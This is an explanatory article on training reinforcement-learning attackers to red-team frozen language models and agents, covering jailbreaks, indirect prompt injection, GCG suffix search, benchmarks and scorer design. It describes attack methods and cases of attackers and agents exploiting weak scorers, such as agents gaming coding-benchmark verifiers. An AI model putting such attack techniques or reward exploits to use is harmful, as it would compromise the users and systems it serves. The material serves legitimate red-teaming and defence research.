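# Training red-teaming attackers by reinforcement learning against a frozen AI system

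## The attacker, the frozen target and the reward

Red teaming is attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as a structured search for the risks that a new system might pose, carried out by people or by AI. People did most of the early work by hand. They are still good at noticing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, but they are slow and expensive. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a large language model (LLM) may meet. Developers therefore automate part of the job, for example by training a second language model to write the attacks.

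The attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt is scored and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. The target is the system under test, which may be a bare language model or a whole application, with filters around the model and tools, such as email, that the model can use. A scorer (a program, a classifier or another language model acting as judge) turns the target's behaviour into a single number, the reward. Each attack also has a goal, the specific failure it should cause, such as a payment to a particular account.

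Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim of training in one line, here slightly simplified:

$$\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[\,R(M(A(g)))\,]$$

The attacker $A$ turns a goal $g$ into an attack, the target $M$ responds to the attack, and the scorer $R$ scores the response with a number. Training searches for the attacker with the highest average score over all the goals. When the target is frozen, only $A$ changes.

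### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and writes a message meant to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse.

In a prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else plants text in a web page, an email or a shared document, and an agent (a model that acts through tools) reads that text while doing the user's task and obeys it. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, give the example of a user who asks a health app for reviews of a dentist. One of the reviews is really an instruction to book an appointment. If the agent books it, the attack has worked. Booking an appointment is a perfectly ordinary thing for such an agent to do, and it counts as a failure here only because the instruction came from a stranger. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the weakness to the fact that language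 models take in everything as text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. (Some researchers also use "prompt injection" for a user's own message that overrides the developer's instructions. The sense here is the indirect one, where the text arrives through a third party.)

Jailbreaks and injections need different scoring. A general classifier for harmful text can judge many jailbreaks. An injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not want, and Beutel and colleagues point out that no single grader covers all of those, so each goal needs its own test. Injections are also less likely to succeed by chance, since a payment to the wrong account, for example, scores zero. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, note that methods for finding jailbreaks push a model towards compliance in general, whereas an injection has to produce one particular tool call with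 the right details.

### One round of training

A prompt-injection experiment makes a good first example because its scoring is so simple. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the attacker. In its basic form, a round of their training goes like this:

1. The training program draws eight goals from a set of 310.
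2. The attacker writes eight different attacks for each goal.
3. The program places each attack inside a tool's output, and the target processes that output as it would any other.
4. A parser checks whether the target took the intended action with the correct parameters. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not.
5. The program compares the eight rewards within each goal and adjusts the attacker, so that attacks above their group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

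The next round then begins with the adjusted attacker. Wen and colleagues set the training to run for 40 passes through the goals, or about 99,000 attacks.

An episode is one complete attempt, from the attacker's first word to the reward. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attacker picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the goal, the user's task and the tokens so far. The text ends when the attacker emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The target sees the attack only after it is complete, so there is no reward before then. A 300-token attack therefore receives a single reward, which doesn't show which tokens contributed to the result.

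The size of a round varies considerably. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trains a jailbreak attacker on 96 goals with 16 attacks each, or 1,536 attacks before every update. The reward again depends only on whether the attack succeeds. The update excludes goals on which all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, because it compares rewards within each group and these are all the same. The program then picks at most 512 of the remaining attacks at random.

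In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) run 50 rounds of 48 attacks, with twelve attacks for each of four goals. They work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and their target is a financial-services application with guardrails, which are filters that screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. Their scorer returns a graded number between 0 and 1. Before each update, their program discards near-duplicate attacks and episodes in which the service or the scorer failed. The part of the program that updates the attacker receives a finished batch of scored attacks and never contacts the target.

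### What "frozen" covers

A frozen target keeps the same weights and configuration (its instructions, filters and tools) for as long as the attacker trains. In one run of Tava's experiments, the target stays at its original weights for all 24 attacker updates. In a comparison run, the target also learns, with an update after every second attacker update. This is called co-training.

A frozen target can still give different answers to the same prompt. A language model normally draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Testers can remove this randomness by making the model always take its most likely token. Mazeika and colleagues assume that setting in their definitions, and Tava applies it to the target. If the randomness stays on, a reward of 1 is the result of a single draw, so an attack that works one time in ten will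 sometimes score as high as one that always works.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested attacks on Google's PaLM 2 with random sampling turned on, checked eight replies to each attack, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. If the replies are independent, an attack with a one-in-ten chance per reply passes that test 57 percent of the time. The test is a fair measure of what a persistent user could get out of the model, but a poor measure of how likely a single reply is to be harmful.

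Hosted models raise a further problem, since the tester does not hold the weights and cannot confirm that they stayed the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company had moved all users of its browser agent to a newly trained model. A provider could also make such a change without announcing it, and an attacker in training at the time would then have learned from two different models under the same name.

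The access route to a hosted model can also affect results. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, through the reseller OpenRouter, which put an extra Amazon filter in front of it. They think the filter probably explains part of their low success rate (12.59 percent), so the figure reflects the model and filter together. Testers can guarantee that an open model is frozen if they run it on their own machine, but they can only assume that a hosted model is, so the date, version and access route belong in the record.

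### Attack success rate and four benchmarks

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour $y$ and a set of $N$ attacks $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),\, y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target's reply to attack $i$, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not.

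That is a share of attacks, but many papers instead report the share of goals achieved, which depends heavily on the number of tries per goal. ASR@1 allows one attack per goal, while ASR@10 allows ten and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR@1 of 29.8 percent and an ASR@10 of 93.3 percent for its main method against GPT-4o. A success rate therefore means very little without the number of tries.

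Researchers mostly take their goals from a few public benchmarks, and four of them recur in this field. Two are for jailbreaks:

- **AdvBench**, from Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful instructions. An attack succeeds if the target makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which may take a human to judge.
- **HarmBench** has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and the rest involving images. A trained classifier decides whether the target's reply exhibits the behaviour, with a separate text-matching test for copyrighted material.

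The other two are for prompt injection:

- **InjecAgent** pairs 17 user requests with 62 malicious instructions, for 1,054 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent runs the harmful tool. Where the aim is to steal data, the agent must both retrieve the data and send it to the attacker.
- **AgentDojo** puts the agent in a simulated workplace, bank, travel agency or Slack team. It launched with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. Code inspects the state of the simulation to see whether the attacker's goal has come about, for example whether money has moved.

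AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and Chen and colleagues ran 949. Debenedetti and colleagues used code as the scorer because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

Papers that use the same benchmark may score attacks differently. Ziakas and colleagues use AdvBench (they count 520 instructions) and treat a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Tava takes goals from AdvBench but scores attacks with the HarmBench classifier. Mazeika and colleagues found that under the older phrase-matching tests, the number of tokens the target generates could change the success rate by up to 30 percent. InjecAgent's headline rates leave out cases where the agent's output was malformed, which can make an agent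 look better or worse depending on how often that happens. Comparisons between papers are therefore shaky, much more so than comparisons within one paper.

### From a classifier's score to GRPO

The idea of training one language model to red-team another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the attacker was also Gopher. The reward was a smaller classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The method didn't require access to the internals of the chatbot or the classifier.

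Before reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7 percent drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40 percent in the most aggressive setting, but 78 percent of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible". The attacker had settled on one kind of question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Later work has continued to find both the higher success rate and the narrow range of attacks.

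Over the next two years, researchers worked on the reward and on reducing repetitive attacks. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI credit Casper and colleagues (2023) with including classifier training in the process, and Hong and colleagues (2024) with adding a training term that discourages the attacker from repeating a few attacks. Beutel and colleagues themselves had a language model invent many different goals, each with its own success criterion. This let them train attackers for indirect prompt injection, for which they knew of no published method.

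From 2025, it became common to train attackers using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and LoRA adapters. GRPO judges each attack against the average of its group, whereas the algorithm used by Perez and colleagues and the later, more popular PPO need a second learned component to predict the expected reward. Wen and colleagues describe that component as often unstable and compute-intensive to train, particularly for prompt injection. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that is trained while the original model's weights stay fixed. With both methods, Wen and colleagues could run every experiment on a single server.

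*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) was an early attacker trained with GRPO, and most of the work described above followed within a year and a half. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) applies GRPO to the defender as well as the attacker. Not all of these projects train against a target. Ziakas and colleagues mainly reward the attacker for writing prompts that a safety classifier labels unsafe, and use the target only afterwards, to choose among ten attackers with different styles.

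### Who trains attackers, and what for

Much of this research comes from companies with systems to protect, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Commonwealth Bank. Other researchers work at universities such as ETH Zurich and Imperial College London.

One use of a trained attacker is to measure how robust a system is, ideally before release. Fixed lists of attacks can badly overstate robustness. On a set of InjecAgent cases held out from training, Wen and colleagues found that the benchmark's standard attacks never succeeded against GPT-5, while their trained attacker succeeded 72 percent of the time. Even results from a strong attacker can become outdated because, as OpenAI acknowledges, red teaming captures the risks at one moment, and they may change as models evolve.

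The other use is to produce training data for defences. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) refers to the "break-fix" cycle, in which the failures that red teaming uncovers feed back into safety training. OpenAI runs such a cycle for its Atlas browser agent, training new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritising the attacks that currently work. Besides receiving a reward, that attacker can test drafts in a simulator while composing an attack and read the target's full reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see.

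Tava's co-trained runs show the cycle on a small scale. Each update trains the target on at most 64 examples built from successful attacks, mixed with 32 built from harmless requests. The harmless requests are included because a model trained only on attacks may start refusing ordinary questions too.

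## Why the attacker can learn without the target's gradients

The attacker learns from gradients, as other language models do, so the term "gradient-free" is misleading for this kind of training. A gradient shows, for each weight, how much a small change in that weight would change some quantity. The training program calculates how each of the attacker's weights affects the probability of the attacks the attacker wrote, then adjusts those weights. But no gradient passes through the target, its tools or the scorer.

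### The policy-gradient identity

Take a single goal. An attacker with weights $\theta$ writes attack $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(x)$, and that attack earns reward $R(x)$. The attacker's average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, R(x)$$

where the sum runs over every possible attack. A change in $\theta$ alters how often the attacker writes each attack. It doesn't alter what an attack earns, because the target and scorer stay fixed. The derivative therefore applies only to the probabilities:

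$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. However, the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

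The right-hand side is an average over attacks that the attacker writes, so the program can estimate it from a sample. For each attack, the program multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability. It only has to observe the reward, and it computes the gradient from the attacker's own weights.

Several groups derived the identity in the 1960s, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE, a name from a 1992 paper by Williams. It requires a policy that the program can sample from and differentiate, such as a language model. The reward can come from any process whose outcome the program can observe.

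If the target's replies vary by chance, $R(x)$ is the average reward of attack $x$, and a single observed reward is a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average. In co-training, however, the attacker's objective $R$ itself changes as the defender learns.

### One update by hand

Suppose only two attacks are possible. Attack A always fails (reward 0), and attack B always succeeds (reward 1). The attacker initially writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A single weight $\theta$ controls the choice, with $\pi(B) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $\theta$ starts at about −2.20.

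For this formula, the derivative of $\log \pi(B)$ is $1 - \pi(B) = 0.9$, and the derivative of $\log \pi(A)$ is $-\pi(B) = -0.1$. The identity gives

$$\nabla J = 0.9 \times 0 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$$

Direct calculation gives the same result. The average reward here is $\pi(B)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.09 to $\theta$, which raises the probability of B from 0.100 to 0.108.

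In real training the program can't average over all possible attacks, so it uses the ones the attacker wrote. Suppose it samples one attack. Nine times in ten that is A, the reward is 0, so the estimate is 0 and nothing changes. One time in ten it is B, the estimate is 0.9, and the probability of B rises to about 0.215. The estimates average 0.09, which is the correct value, but no single estimate is close to it.

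The program doesn't need information about why B works, but the attacker must write B at least occasionally, since an attack it never writes can't earn a reward.

### Why subtracting a baseline helps

A baseline is a number $b$ that the program subtracts from each reward before the update. It stands for the reward one would have expected anyway. Subtracting it doesn't change the average estimate, because the extra term comes to zero:

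$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = b \sum_x \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. The spread of the estimates does change, as the two-attack example shows:

| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
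| 0 (none) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 (the average reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 (the best value here) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.1, failures become useful too, because each draw of A now makes A slightly less likely. A baseline of 0.9 removes the variance entirely, but a tester wouldn't know the probabilities and rewards needed to find that value. With many possible attacks and millions of weights, no single number would remove all the variance.

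Subtracting a baseline reduces variance more when the rewards are far from zero. If the scorer returned 10 for a failure and 11 for a success, B would be better than A by the same amount as before, but the variance without a baseline would be about 10.7. Subtracting the average reward, 10.1, lowers it to 0.058. A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance, so *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) claims a reduction only for appropriate choices.

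The proof treats the baseline $b$ as a constant, so $b$ must not depend on which attack the attacker sampled. *ARCA* (2026) states this condition for each token. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends a moving average of all rewards so far as a strong choice that needs no extra parameters. This is rather crude for red teaming, since a success on an easy goal would count as much as a success on a hard one. GRPO instead uses the average reward for attacks on the same goal.

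### The price of a single number

The log-probability of an attack is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The program multiplies this sum by one number, the reward minus the baseline. When an attack succeeds, the update raises the probability of every token in it, including filler that made no difference. The filler's effect averages out over many episodes, because filler turns up in failures about as often as in successes, but until then it adds noise to the updates. Early work on language models used this method in its plain form, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the high variance of its estimates to this equal treatment of tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes assigning credit to individual tokens as still an active area of research.

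A rough count shows how little information the attacker gets from rewards alone. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that ordinary supervised training, which has a correct answer for every token, supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas a policy gradient gets a roughly constant amount per episode. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the 99,000 or so attacks in Wen and colleagues' training schedule could supply at most 99,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. The true figure would be lower, because a predictable reward carries less than a full bit. Each result carries about 0.47 bits if one attack in ten succeeds, and about 0.08 if one in a hundred does.

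*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning on language models puzzling because the training provides so little information. It mentions a common view that such training can only bring out behaviour the base model already has. For attackers, that view fits at least some of the evidence. An attacker that starts as a language model can already write fluent, persuasive English. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker often settled on a fixed opening and closing that it wrapped around any goal, and it takes few bits to select such a short template.

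An attacker can get more detail from each attack with methods such as VinePPO, which Yang and colleagues survey. VinePPO returns to intermediate points in a text, generates several continuations from each, and uses their rewards to estimate how promising that point was. Each continuation is another attack to run against the target, so the extra detail requires extra queries.

### Four levels of access

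How much a tester can learn from one attempt depends on what the target reveals. At the most generous level the tester has everything inside the model. *SoK* (2026) lists parameters, gradients, raw output scores, attention scores and hidden representations. The best-known method at this level is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks. It searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request:

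1. The program starts with a suffix of placeholder tokens. It computes a loss, which is the negative log-probability that the target begins its reply by agreeing to the request.
2. It runs backpropagation through the target to the suffix. For every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, this gives an estimate of how the loss would change if that token went there.
3. It keeps the most promising tokens for each position.
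4. It picks a random batch of these swaps and runs each one through the target to measure the real loss.
5. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

The fourth step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one token for another is a large one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient attacks on text brittle for this reason. An attack's success therefore depends heavily on how it uses the gradient to search for replacements. AutoPrompt, an older method, also uses token gradients but tries replacements at only one position per step. When Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make the target produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88 percent of the time, AutoPrompt succeeded 25 percent of the time, and two other gradient-based methods never succeeded.

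GCG doesn't train an attacker. It uses gradients to change the text directly and outputs a string. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr ran it for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 candidates in a single run. A separate variant searches for one string that works across many tasks and needs much more compute per run.

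A tester with slightly less access can see the probabilities that the target assigns to tokens, but not its gradients. In *Atoxia*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) train an attacker with this level of access, which they call gray-box. The attacker receives a toxic answer and writes a question, together with the opening words of a reply. Its reward is the log-probability that the frozen target would continue with the toxic answer. This gives the attacker a graded signal to learn from, because a near miss scores higher than a hopeless attempt even if the target would refuse both times. The tester must be able to obtain the target's probability for a particular text and put words at the start of its reply, neither of which is possible in an ordinary chat window.

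Many testers see only the target's full replies. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024) used only these replies. They trained a small language model to adapt suffixes that GCG had found on one model to another. The reward measured how close in meaning the new target's reply was to a sentence agreeing to the request. This score is also graded, but a reply can sound agreeable without containing anything harmful.

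With the least access, the tester learns only whether the attack worked, which is all that the 0-or-1 reward used by Wen and colleagues requires. The term "black-box" usually covers both this case and access to the target's full replies, but an outside adversary may not see those replies. In an indirect injection, they go to the user, and the adversary may see only the result, for example that a payment arrived. Chen and colleagues therefore treat access to the target's full output as a stronger assumption than their own. Their main experiments do use a second signal, whether the user's original task also succeeded, but they acknowledge that this would normally be available only to the developer or in an environment that the attacker controls.

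### Reasons for using only the reward

The most practical reason is that a hosted model may not expose its gradients. An outside tester could instead run GCG on an open model and try the resulting suffix on the hosted one. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, with success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hofer and colleagues had much less success with newer models. Even in cases selected because GCG had worked on the small open model Qwen3-4B, its suffixes succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to use an attacker that learns without gradients, but this reason doesn't apply to a company testing its own model, because it can compute the gradients itself.

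Even insiders lack useful gradients for parts of the system. A parser that returns 1 for a correct payment and 0 for anything else gives the same output after almost any small change, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. If the agent searches a mailbox, no derivative connects the wording of the search to the emails that come back. The policy gradient doesn't need these derivatives because it treats the whole system as one function from an attack to a number.

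This argument is strongest for an agent that takes many steps. When a single model responds to one message, the log-probability of a given reply is differentiable. A neural-network filter also has gradients, at least up to the threshold for blocking. A developer could use gradients for the parts that have them and then test the complete system.

Chen and colleagues' third argument is that general compliance differs from making an exact tool call. GCG needs a differentiable proxy for success, usually the probability that the target starts to comply. In a prompt injection, that probability can rise without the right tool call becoming any more likely.

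Hofer and colleagues tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes and revises attacks while another, the judge, scores them. The judge rated how far the agent's first response seemed to show an intent to follow the injected instruction. Only 52.3 percent of the attacks that the judge rated as likely to succeed against Qwen3-4B did so. The rest failed when the agent tried to carry them out.

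The mismatch between the stand-in and the true goal is real, but the closest stand-in may be the hardest to optimise. GCG can maximise the probability of the tool call itself, and Hofer and colleagues tried this on a reduced set of tasks. It did worse than targeting a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to the specific action, such as deleting all the files in a directory. They had expected trouble because tool calls use many tokens and break easily if the syntax is slightly off.

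Chen and colleagues also attribute GCG's lower success rate in their comparison (23 percent, against 42.5 percent for their own method on Qwen3-4B) to this mismatch. The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because the two methods also search in completely different ways. Their own method's reward combines the success flag with another language model's score for whether each new attack looks more promising than the best so far. That score is also a stand-in for success, although the true result remains part of the reward.

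### The case for using gradients

A developer testing its own model can use the target's gradients as well as the single reward from each attack. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one backward pass estimates the effect of 640,000 single-token swaps. A policy gradient would need an enormous number of episodes to collect that much information. If the developer wants to find out how bad the failures can get, ignoring the target's gradients could make the system look safer than it is.

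It is less clear how much those estimates help in practice. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random and kept everything else the same. On two of AgentDojo's four environments, with Qwen3-4B as the target, the random version succeeded about 33 percent of the time and the gradient-guided version about 25 percent. They also cite another project, RAILS, in which a gradient-free search matched gradient-based jailbreaking.

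*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) seems to conflict with Hofer and colleagues' result. It replaces GCG's exact gradients with predicted ones that take less compute, and finds that the resulting suffixes do about as well as those from ordinary GCG and substantially better than blind random ones. The two results are compatible if, as its name suggests, the blind baseline also does without the loss. The random version in Hofer and colleagues' experiment used no gradients, but it depended heavily on token probabilities because it measured the exact loss of every candidate and kept the best.

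That experiment suggests that, for this kind of search, most of the benefit of inside access comes from knowing which of two failed attacks was closer to succeeding. A success flag doesn't provide that information, so the experiment doesn't show that a flag is enough. A developer with access to token probabilities has a good reason to include them in the reward, at least while most attacks are failing, and to keep the success flag as the final test.

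The two approaches may also find different weaknesses, so a developer who has the resources for both has reason to run both. GCG tends to produce strings of odd tokens, which a filter for improbable text can catch. Wen and colleagues' attacker writes readable sentences that pass such filters.

### Methods with no gradients at all

Some methods don't compute gradients even for the attacker. Evolution strategies search over its weights. The program makes $n$ copies of the attacker, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and lets every copy write attacks. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that earned the highest rewards:

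$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for copy $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. The rule follows from the same identity as before, except that the random choice is over weights instead of tokens. *Iterative RandOpt* draws this parallel, classifying methods such as GRPO as search over actions and the use of perturbed copies of a model as search over weights.

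The program only needs to run the attacker, not backpropagate through it, which saves memory. But the credit problem is no easier, because the program has only one reward per copy to work out how to change every weight. Even the smallest LoRA adapter that Thinking Machines describes for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights. A baseline helps for the same reason as before. None of the attackers described so far learned this way.

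Evolutionary search over text does not update any weights. The program keeps a pool of attacks, changes some of them, scores the new versions and keeps the best. The changes can be random, or a language model can rewrite the attack. A simple random version by Chen and colleagues alters 30 percent of the best suffix at each step. TAP is similar, but its attacker also sees its earlier attempts and the target's replies. The attacker can improve during a search, but what it learns is held only in the conversation and is lost when the search ends.

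These searches are simpler to set up than training and can be nearly as good on weak targets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, evolutionary search came within a few points of their trained attacker on Qwen3-4B but fell far behind on GPT-5-nano (13.9 percent against 36.57 percent). A trained attacker may also be able to write attacks for goals it has never seen, and Wen and colleagues train across hundreds of goals for this purpose. Chen and colleagues' main experiments instead train separately on each pair of user task and goal, with at most 260 queries per pair, so the training there serves much the same purpose as a search.

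## Turning the target's behaviour into a reward that can be trusted

The attacker learns what counts as a failure by the target only from the reward. If the scorer gives the full reward for a harmless reply, the next update makes that attack more likely, just as it would after a real success. A tester therefore needs to know how often the scorer is wrong and whether an attacker could learn to cause those errors.

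### Four kinds of scorer

A program that checks which action the target took is usually the most trustworthy scorer. It suits agents because it can check whether a payment reached the wrong account, and persuasive text can't change the result. Wen and colleagues' parser and AgentDojo's inspection of the simulated bank both work this way. The check still has to cover everything that matters. If a parser looked at the recipient of a payment but not the amount, an attacker could earn full reward for a payment of zero. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists several similar gaps that AI agents have found in coding benchmarks that score by running code, including exploits of a project's version history on SWE-bench and loopholes in KernelBench's verification code.

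String matching suits failures that consist of particular text, such as a leaked password. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but the text can appear without the harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment at NVIDIA that trained an attacker to make other models write malware. The reward came from garak, an open-source tool for security-testing language models. Its detector only checked whether the reply contained code, because no simple program can tell malicious code from safe code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and any code in the reply counted as a success. When the researchers later used the same detector for evaluation, it also missed code in PowerShell, a language its patterns didn't cover.

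A trained classifier can recognise harm that matching fixed phrases would miss. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) rewards its attacker with the 0-or-1 output of a separate safety model, multiplied by a score for correct formatting. But a classifier's coverage is limited by its training data, and Padmakumar and colleagues point out that safety datasets contain few if any examples of malware or data theft.

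For goals that no classifier covers, testers give a judge model written criteria (a rubric). In their main experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues had one model write five yes/no questions for each goal and another model answer them. They found no significant exploitation of this scorer. They had also switched from one goal to many and given the attacker more detailed instructions, so the rubrics may not fully explain this result.

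Classifiers and judges often look accurate when researchers validate them on ordinary replies, but they can be unreliable on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them on such replies, using 6,642 human labels, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45 percent on one model's replies. These results somewhat overstate the problem, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. However, the flagged replies matter most in training because they are the ones that earn reward.

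### One reward scale for six kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues use a different scorer for each kind of failure in their financial-services application:

| Failure the attacker tries to cause | Scorer | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that breaks policy in general | Judge model | Grades how well the reply complies with the policy |
| Breach of one specific policy | Judge model | Grades against that policy's criterion, and cancels the credit if the failure is unrelated |
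| Leak of the application's hidden instructions | Fixed rule | Looks for any run of eight consecutive words or tokens from known instructions |
| Personal data slipping past a detector | Local model | Uses the detector's own confidence, token by token |
| Inconsistent service | Fixed rule | Compares results across rephrasings of the same request |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Status check | Reads whether the system refused, with no judge |

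Every scorer returns a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, where a lower score means a more successful attack. The attacker's reward is

$$r = 1 - c$$

A score of $c < 0.25$, or a reward above 0.75, counts as a break. The attacker trains on the whole scale, so its average reward could climb from 0.1 to 0.7 without a single break. A rising reward curve therefore does not by itself show that the attacker has broken the target.

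Two rules deal with failed measurements. If the target returns an empty reply, or the program can't read the scorer's output, the program sets $c = 1$, which gives the attack no reward. It then leaves that episode out of the update. Otherwise, an attack made during an outage would score below its group's average, and the attacker would wrongly learn to avoid it. Neither rule catches a filter that lets everything through when it breaks down, because the reply then looks normal.

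Some applications have an input filter that can block a message before it reaches the model. If a blocked message and a refusal by the model both earn zero, the attacker gets no credit for learning to pass the filter. Liu and colleagues' design for such systems gives a blocked message $c = 1$ and can give an intermediate score to an attack that passes the filter and draws a reply. Harmless messages also pass filters, so this partial reward has to stay well below the reward for a break. The specialist targets in their paper filter outputs rather than inputs and don't use this partial reward.

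### Informative, valid and aimed at the right goal

Liu and colleagues distinguish three requirements for a reward. It must be informative, separating stronger attacks from weaker ones. It must be valid, so that a high score reflects a real failure of the guardrail and not a fault in the test equipment. It must also have what they call goal integrity, which means that the failure is the one the attacker was aiming for.

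A reward stops being informative when every attack in a group gets the same score. Graded scores make this less common. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect while training a Llama model to refuse harmful requests. Rounding a judge's output to 0 or 1 gave eight identical rewards in 92 percent of the groups for harmful prompts, so the model learned nothing from them. Using the same judge's probability directly lowered the share to 70–75 percent.

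A finely graded reward can still be invalid. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacker trained against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacker chose both the attack and the word that the target had to output. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score but gave no evidence about the defence.

Liu and colleagues illustrate a failure of goal integrity with a hypothetical attack whose goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The target's reply contains no recipe but reveals a woman's email address and phone number. This is a real and perhaps serious failure that a tester would want to record, but rewarding it would train the attacker as if its approach to getting the recipe had worked.

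### Checking that the personal data is there

One of Liu and colleagues' tests concerns validity. In their personal-data task, the attacker is given a value, such as a phone number, and must write a text that contains it without a detector flagging it. The easiest way to avoid being flagged is to leave the number out. The detector then correctly finds nothing, but a naive scorer counts this as a successful evasion. Changing one digit has the same effect.

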